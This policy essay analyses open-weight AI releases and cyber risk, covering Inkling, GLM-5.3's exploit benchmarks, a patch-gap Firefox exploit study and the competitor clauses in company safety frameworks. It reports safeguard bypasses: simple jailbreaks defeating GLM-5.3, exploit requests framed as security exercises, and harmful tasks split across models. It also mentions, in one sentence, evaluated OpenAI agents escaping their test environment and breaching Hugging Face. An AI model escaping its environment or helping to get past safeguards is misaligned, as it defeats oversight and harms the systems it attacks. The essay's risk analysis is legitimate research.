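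This makes gpt-oss less of a concern, because an attacker can now download a better model. It also raises the baseline for the next developer. Wallace and colleagues warned that risk could build up this way over successive open releases. They recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, and thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

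Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. It explained its reasoning two weeks later, in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which also covers the smaller Inkling-Small. The company asks two questions before a release:

- Is the model safe? This covers the harmful tasks it can do, how accessible it is and what happens if somebody removes its safeguards.
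- Is the ecosystem ready? This covers whether organisations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether defenders have good tools of their own.

Neither of OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss covered defences, unlike some steps in Kapoor and colleagues' framework. Defences matter because the same model does less damage where defenders have already fixed the flaws it can find.

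In practice, Thinking Machines based its decision on Inkling mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, it did not treat equal capability as enough, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful capabilities easier to use. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so few people can run it on their own hardware, but Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) offered one-click setup of Inkling-Small on a hosted server.

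Thinking Machines ran its own tests, retrained the models to estimate the worst case and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in its own tests, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) said Inkling's model card was much shorter than he expected from an American AI company.

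Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages. A developer could first give a small group access through its own servers, then open the service to the public with monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. It could also let customers retrain the model on its servers, which allows more misuse than ordinary access but less than publishing the weights. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can watch for misuse, revoke access, and learn from mistakes before they become permanent. Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

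The company would presumably have withheld either Inkling model if it had found that the model materially added risk, whether through greater capability or easier use. It has not published a threshold for material added risk. It lists how to measure the ecosystem's readiness as an open question and plans to publish "stop conditions" later, so outsiders can't tell which answer to the second question would have prevented a release.

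OpenAI's approach had one advantage over a purely marginal test, because its High threshold set a limit regardless of what other companies had released, even though the threshold's exact criteria were secret.

Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today can become less risky to release as the ecosystem changes. If defenders use the delay to fix their systems, the eventual release does less harm.

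## The GLM-5.3 release of 2026, close to the strongest closed models

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write advanced exploits, only to selected organisations. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at writing them. Defenders therefore had about four months before a model with similar abilities was public. British authorities have reported more attacks using AI since September, but nobody has shown how many of them depended on GLM-5.3.

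### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it limited access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

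The US government then restricted the next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use them, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for everybody.

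Four days after that order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that it rivalled the best publicly available American models at agentic tasks and cost roughly half as much to run.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's full abilities, in controlled environments. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release.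 The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability grew faster during this training than the company expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

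### Level at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them

Z.ai published these results. "Best closed model" means the highest score by a closed model in its comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

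GLM-5.3 was therefore level with the best closed models at finding flaws, but solved fewer than half as many of the exploit tasks in ExploitGym. (The six hours are not real time. Z.ai adjusted the limit for how fast each model produces text.)

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already run ExploitBench on several models. The test uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI and Z.ai ran the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 are only three points apart, so the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 can reasonably be compared with CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a similar result from another comparison, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts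 and Mythos Preview in 56. By August, Z.ai had nearly caught up with Anthropic's model of April, but the strongest closed models had improved further by then.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, although one success doesn't show that the model can complete a scenario reliably.

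OpenAI had justified the release of gpt-oss partly by pointing to open models that were about as capable. Z.ai could not have said this about exploits, because Kimi K3, a leading open model at the time, scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench. Mythos was not a realistic alternative for most criminals either, because Anthropic controlled who could use it. GLM-5.3 therefore gave ordinary attackers something they could not get from other open models or from Mythos, at least judging by benchmark scores.

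### A lag of four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the age of a closed model when an open model first matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before GLM-5.3 came out, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

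The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

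CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, however, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, although the model nearly matched Mythos Preview, which suggests a lag of about four and a half months. In a private test described in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the older GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting ten sets of flaws that had never been public. The lag depends on the task, so a single figure for hacking is only a rough guide.

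Models separated by a short lag can also differ greatly in ability. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month before GLM-5.2's release. The lag of four to seven months is how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, and AISI cautions that it does not predict how soon they will match the much larger improvement that came with Mythos.

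### What defenders can do with the time

If an open model will match a closed one in a few months, restricting the closed one only delays attackers. Whether the delay prevents any harm depends on what defenders do in that time.

As an invented example, suppose a new model lets attackers exploit 1,000 flaws, and each flaw leads to one extra attack a month until defenders fix it. Defenders with the same model can fix 100 flaws a month. If both sides get the model at once, there are 1,000 extra attacks in the first month, 900 in the second and so on, for a total of 5,500.

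| Defenders' head start | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Total extra attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Two months | 800 | 3,600 |
| Five months | 500 | 1,500 |
| Five months, but nobody fixes anything until attackers have the model | 1,000 | 5,500 |

A five-month head start prevents 4,000 of the 5,500 attacks if defenders use it. If they don't, all 5,500 still happen, five months later. The marginal risk of releasing the model openly on the first day is therefore 4,000 extra attacks if defenders would have used the head start, and otherwise only the same attacks happening five months earlier. If defenders do use the head start, cutting it from five months to two more than doubles the number of attacks.

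The real numbers are unknown, and the example oversimplifies the head start. Attacks would push defenders to work faster, so 100 fixes a month is probably too low for the first row. Defenders also found 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos, but those discoveries protect users only after somebody writes the patches and users install them.

By that standard, Z.ai's 11 days were very short. Cyentia's earlier data showed that organisations took about a month to fix half of their vulnerable systems after a patch came out. Z.ai did offer defenders some help. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. (Axios says that over 1,000 were critical or high.) Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Such help can continue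 after the weights come out, but attackers can then run the same searches.

### Whether restriction still made sense

In a Lawfare article of 26 June, written after GLM-5.2 but before GLM-5.3, Tom Uren called efforts to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems, for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a home computer. He thought strict safeguards and export bans on closed models would achieve little.

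He was probably right that the restrictions would not last, but a restriction that fails after five months can still prevent harm, as in the third row of the table. The improvements he wanted also take time, which makes a delay more valuable. His evidence was mostly about routine hacking. He noted that the open model Kimi 2.5 was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws, and that open models were mainly speeding up experts' work. Open models may well have made restriction pointless for routine hacking by June, but they had not yet done so for advanced exploits.

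Khawam falls between the two, arguing that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the warnings came from its competitors. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues went further in Anthropic's report of 29 September. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious people.

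In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. These results matter mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove the safeguards altogether, so even an excellent score on these tests would not have made the release safe.

GLM-5.2's safeguards have another weakness. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests, even when the tester used a published jailbreak, but never refused to help build exploits in ten tasks that did not state a malicious purpose.

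Both companies sell closed models and would benefit from rules against open ones, which is a reason to trust the tests more than the warnings. OpenAI's position was also awkward because, a few weeks earlier, AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after safeguards on American models prevented those models from helping, according to Axios.

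The open model clearly helped a defender who could not get the same help elsewhere, but it's harder to say how much such help reduces the total harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue's view that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated. Delangue is partly right about popular software, because a fix protects every computer that installs it, but many organisations install fixes late or not at all.

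### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, disputed the warnings. On 6 October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but that the release would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

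His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached the level of Mythos. Its weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. Blanco adds that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then. Some people had predicted much worse. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster".

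But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had used Mythos for more than four months, so Lambert was drawing a conclusion about the first row of the table from something like the third. If the head start had worked, September would have been fairly quiet even if an open release in April would have done great damage. It would also have been quiet if the danger had been small all along. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the number of attacks in September.

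A month is also a short time to look for effects. Criminals took about a year to make much use of the leaked Babuk code, and investigators often need weeks or months to work out how an attack happened. But Mirai's new operators appeared within days, so Lambert's question was fair to ask after a month, as long as he treated the answer as provisional.

Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected that the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense, and he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. He also thought he should have given more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

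The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Lambert and the people he criticised could agree on how many attacks had occurred and still disagree about whether the result was "fine", depending on whether they compared a large, costly repair of the world's software with the collapse of public infrastructure or with an ordinary year.

### Six versions of Firefox

On the same day, Epoch AI published a direct test of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing the code for a fix and users receiving the update. Anyone who reads the new code during that time can work out what the flaw was.

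GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build an attack on each version of Firefox, using only the information available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks would have stolen a file from the computer of anyone who merely opened the attacker's web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

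The whole project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. An attacker would also have to pay for some of this, though perhaps much less after reading about the method. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 more on Chrome without success. They described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other host of the model blocked it.

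A closed model, Mythos Preview, had done similar work earlier, building 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. GLM-5.3's success against all six versions doesn't show that it is the better model, because Epoch AI required only one successful attack on each version and let the model choose among the available fixes. But most criminals had no access to Mythos, and they can download GLM-5.3. Before GLM-5.3's release, an attacker would have needed considerable time and expertise to exploit the patch gap.

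This is the clearest example of a model adding something to information that was already public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published every fix. The model turned a fix into an attack. It also found an unpublished flaw, which it needed to get past the protections in the most recent Firefox versions. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

It also complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Each fix that defenders make with AI can help attackers find the flaw, which they can exploit until users install the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but a week is still longer than the two days the model needed.

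The test shows that the attack is possible, but not that criminals are using it. They would still have to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and profit from the stolen files before the next update. The exploit is also weaker than the "elite" exploits in GovAI's model of computer worms, because the victim has to open a page and the attacker gets much less control. The release of GLM-5.3 comes close to the release of an unprotected Mythos that the GovAI researchers were watching for, but the Firefox result alone doesn't show that a novice could build a worm with it.

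### The October disclosures and the reports of more attacks

The October disclosures included serious flaws in widely used software such as GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. Lambert says the number of known vulnerabilities is rising exponentially and cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain.

The wave of disclosures shows that people, probably with the help of AI, were finding existing software flaws much faster, but not that attackers were exploiting them. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, which is what Project Glasswing and Z.ai's scanning programme aimed to bring about, so the wave is consistent with a good outcome as well as a bad one. It becomes harmful where attackers find the flaws first, or exploit them before users install the fixes.

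There is less evidence about the attacks themselves. Lambert noted that reported hacks rose in October, including a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but pointed out that the crypto industry has been hacked too often in the past to be a good indicator of new harm. British authorities have also reported a rise in attacks using AI since September. Better detection could explain part of that rise, because investigators find more AI use once they learn to look for it.

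A real increase in attacks therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown. Lambert's observation that little had changed was reasonable in early October but out of date by the end of the month.

### How much of the rise came from GLM-5.3

The timing fits, since Z.ai released the weights a week before September. But comparing attacks before and after a release isn't enough to identify the cause, as the Zeus study showed. Attackers could also get help from other models.

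Some attackers may have used closed models through stolen or resold accounts. The intruder who broke into at least 14 companies early in the year used a stolen Claude installation. Such attacks would be possible even if no open model existed. Closer checks on accounts might prevent some of them.

Other attackers may have used open models that were already available. GLM-5.3 differed from those models mainly in its ability to write exploits, which many attacks don't need. An attacker can do a lot of damage by trying known methods on many targets, and older models can help with that, as they did in the FortiGate campaign.

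The open models were also cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of two older Claude models. An attacker who cares mainly about cost might prefer the weaker DeepSeek model. Attackers were already using open-source AI agents before GLM-5.3 was available to download. In the week of its announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used such agents, according to Axios.

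For these reasons, GLM-5.3 probably accounts for only part of the rise, perhaps a small part. Open models as a group probably account for more. The two shares differ because the baselines differ, as in the example of the six models. If GLM-5.3 had never come out, many of the attackers who used it would have chosen Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model and carried out much the same attacks.

The attacks most likely to depend on GLM-5.3 exploit a flaw within days of its fix, in software too well protected for weaker models to attack. An increase in such attacks after 25 August would be much better evidence against the release than an increase in all attacks. Recovered logs showing which model the attacker used would also help, as they did in the case of the 14 companies.

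Any such effect would also be easiest to see in the first months after the release. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to be released in early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Once attackers can download an equal or better model, withholding GLM-5.3 would have prevented little, and attacks carried out with GLM-5.3 are weak evidence of what its release added.

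## Company safety frameworks that use competitors as the baseline

Once anyone can download a model like GLM-5.3, a company with an equally capable closed model may wonder what its safeguards still achieve. Several companies address this in their safety frameworks, their published rules for when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

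### The six companies' clauses

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. It sets itself five conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
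- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but two weeks later it was still applying the framework's capability levels.

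Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it added a broader clause saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add only a little risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

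Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains the old clause. However, competitors now affect the policy in a more basic way. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

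Anthropic can decide that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and still continue, partly because its marginal contribution is small. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small marginal contribution is a major reason for the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it. This procedure requires more disclosure than the old clause, but it also covers a bigger decision, since the old clause applied only to lowering safeguards.

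Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats other companies' models as one factor among several. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. It may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's parameters if similar models are no better protected. In 2025 Google dropped a broader statement that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

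Meta has changed its clause the most. Under its February 2025 framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, that could never apply to either of two equally capable models, such as A and B in the earlier example of a thousand people, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which can be true of both. Meta still picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and plans to publish their test results alongside the new model's.

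The other two companies, Microsoft and Amazon, say less. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond public research and existing tools "such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think these tools might include other models, though the comparison group in Amazon's trial of attack planning had only the internet. Both clauses date from February 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still quoted both frameworks that December.

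No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Anthropic's July policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. On 1 September 2026, a week after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model as the first to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity and said the model required stronger safeguards. This was a weak test of the clause, because nobody had shown that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Astra.

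Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses don't require an announcement, so a competitor's model could influence one of their decisions without outsiders learning of it.

### Fixed baselines for danger, moving baselines for release

Most of these frameworks contain both a fixed and a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in sequence. The first identifies capabilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The second determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go ahead.

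| Company | Baseline for identifying a dangerous capability | Role of competitors' models in the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (for biology) | May justify weaker safeguards, on five conditions |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023 (for novel weapons) | May help justify continuing despite high overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI | One factor in accepting the remaining risk of misuse |
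| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | Already counted at the first stage |

Any of the first three companies can therefore classify a model as dangerous by the fixed baseline and still relax its requirements by the moving one, which at least makes the danger visible. Under Microsoft's approach, a model might get a lower risk rating simply because open models can already do the same things.

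Besides gradual "risk creep," the Forum warns that one irresponsible developer can release a dangerous model and raise the baseline for everybody else at once. As a possible compromise, it suggests that companies commit to standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to know what that baseline is. It doesn't say whether "current baseline" means the typical company or the weakest one, which greatly affects how strict the commitment is. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A clause that refers to the least careful competitor sets a much lower standard.

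### The case for relaxing safeguards

Safeguards take time and money to build, and they sometimes refuse people with good reasons for asking. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on American models hindered its work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. If a safeguard prevents no harm, no benefit offsets these drawbacks.

In the example of the thousand people, suppose model A has perfect safeguards and model B has none. Everyone model A refuses turns to model B, so 80 people succeed whether or not model A has safeguards.

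Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

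Strict rules can also distort the tests that are supposed to trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could mean a ruinous delay under the old rules. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company has less reason to persuade itself that its model is safe if it can openly say that the model is dangerous and that it is continuing because of its competitors.

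Williams and colleagues reply that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for accidents, since a second dangerous airline does not make the first any safer for its passengers. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker can choose between models. They also mention research on dangerous viruses, which is a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, allowing one more may add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have met their own conditions.

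### Three judgements about somebody else's model

Before using such a clause, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues find that the frameworks don't explain how.

A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline first has to show that the model has the dangerous capability. If it overestimates the model, it will relax its own safeguards for no reason. Companies struggle to make this judgement even about their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can retrain and test them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but not with the three Chinese models it used for comparison.

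The company then has to show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is simple for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards. An outsider can count how often a closed model refuses requests, but can't see how the developer monitors accounts or how quickly it bans them. Two companies can also use different methods and get equally good protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

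Finally, the company has to show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. To do so, it must decide what increase counts as meaningful, which safeguards to relax and by how much. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully", and Anthropic's old clause set none for "small".

A mistake at any step can undermine the decision. If a company has an 80% chance of being right at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it will get all three steps right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% figure is invented, and real mistakes would probably not be independent. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to overestimate the capability of its competitor's model and to underestimate both the competitor's safeguards and the effect of its own decision.

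Nobody outside the company has the authority to correct how it interprets its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without some of the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies, reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and that two outside critics disagreed. A phrase like "rigorously confirm" could lead to a similar dispute.

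### Would attackers really use the other model?

The third judgement is hardest to make for misuse because it depends on what attackers would do. An equally capable model elsewhere makes a company's safeguards pointless only if Williams and colleagues' three conditions hold.

Cybercriminals discuss AI models constantly on their forums, so most who look for an unrestricted model can probably find one. Someone without such contacts may know only the most famous chatbots and give up when they refuse.

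OpenAI's conditions create a problem if it lowers its biological safeguards because another company's model is dangerous and poorly protected. Publicly acknowledging the change would tell potential attackers about both models, but outsiders need the announcement to hold OpenAI to its word. The company would have to find a way to make it without pointing attackers to either model.

Using competitors as the baseline assumes that people can easily switch to another model. Moving between two hosted services usually takes a few minutes. Running a large open model is harder, though hosting companies have made it much easier. The assumption probably holds for most determined attackers, and switching is getting easier. The difficulty of switching matters more for people who act on impulse, since even a small obstacle may stop them.

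Williams and colleagues most doubt the condition that an attacker gains no benefit from using both models. They cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on combining models that seem safe separately. An attacker can split a task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one without them. Models can also be good at different things.

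Suppose model A is better at planning and model B is better at programming. Of the thousand people, 80 would succeed with unrestricted access to either model alone, and 110 would succeed with unrestricted access to both. While A's safeguards work, 80 people succeed using B. If A's developer removes those safeguards because B has none, 30 more people succeed, even though neither model is more capable than the other overall.

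The intruder who breached at least 14 companies and the FortiGate attacker both used more than one AI service. Neither case shows that combining services achieved more than a single model would have, so the condition is doubtful but not refuted.

A competitor's behaviour doesn't justify weaker safeguards against accidents. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users gives seriously harmful health advice to two people in every million each year with good safeguards, and ten in every million without them. Removing the safeguards raises the number of victims from 100 to 500 a year. The additional 400 people would be harmed even if a competitor's chatbot were just as dangerous, because they weren't using it. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that escape human control. Google's framework doesn't list other companies' models among the factors for accepting that kind of risk, although the level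 of protection against theft may still depend on them.

The case for competitor clauses is therefore strongest when a well-known, easy-to-use open-weight model is at least as capable at the harmful task in question. Safeguards against that task on a weaker closed model probably prevent little. The frameworks don't limit their clauses to this situation.

### Ten releases that each add 5%

Even perfect judgements would not prevent risk from building up. Suppose every company considers a 5% increase over the current level acceptable, and ten releases in a row each add exactly that much. Because each increase applies to a level that the previous releases have already raised, the increases compound:

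risk after *n* releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

| Release | Total risk (start = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 207.9 | 5% | 108% |

If risk starts at 100 units and each company correctly reports that its release raises it by 5%, risk is about 63% higher after ten releases. The first release adds 5 units and the tenth adds 7.8, so companies using the same percentage gradually allow themselves larger increases. Limiting each release to 5 units would avoid the compounding, but risk would still end up 50% higher.

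Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would reveal the trend. If the companies had agreed that risk must never rise more than 25% above its starting level, they would have had to stop the fifth release or strengthen their safeguards first.

The companies probably couldn't measure an increase of 5%. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out that AI doubled their success rate. If each release raised risk by 10% and the companies mistook it for 5%, risk after ten releases would be 159% higher than before the first.

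This example illustrates how small increases accumulate and is not a forecast. A release that only matches existing models may add nothing, and defenders can reduce the total between releases. A fixed baseline also leaves open what the tenth company should do. That company could prevent only 7.8 of the 62.9 units by holding back. The other nine would have had to hold back to prevent the rest, so Williams and colleagues want a regulator or some other body to monitor the total.

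### Races to weaker safeguards, and to stronger ones

Williams and colleagues call small increases in risk the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster problem, in which one company abandons its safeguards and gives the others a reason to do the same because they measure themselves against their competitors.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer limits this race. Suppose five companies each block 95% of harmful requests, and one of them drops to 40%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other four could fall only to 41%. Two companies also couldn't both cite each other to justify weaker safeguards, since each would have to be more protective than the other. But the least careful company still determines how far the others may fall. A drop from 95% to 41% would matter a great deal if many attackers had not yet found the first company's model.

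Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. In an appendix, Anthropic makes commitments for models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, it will match or exceed those protections. A single secretive competitor would make the second commitment inapplicable, though Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances too.

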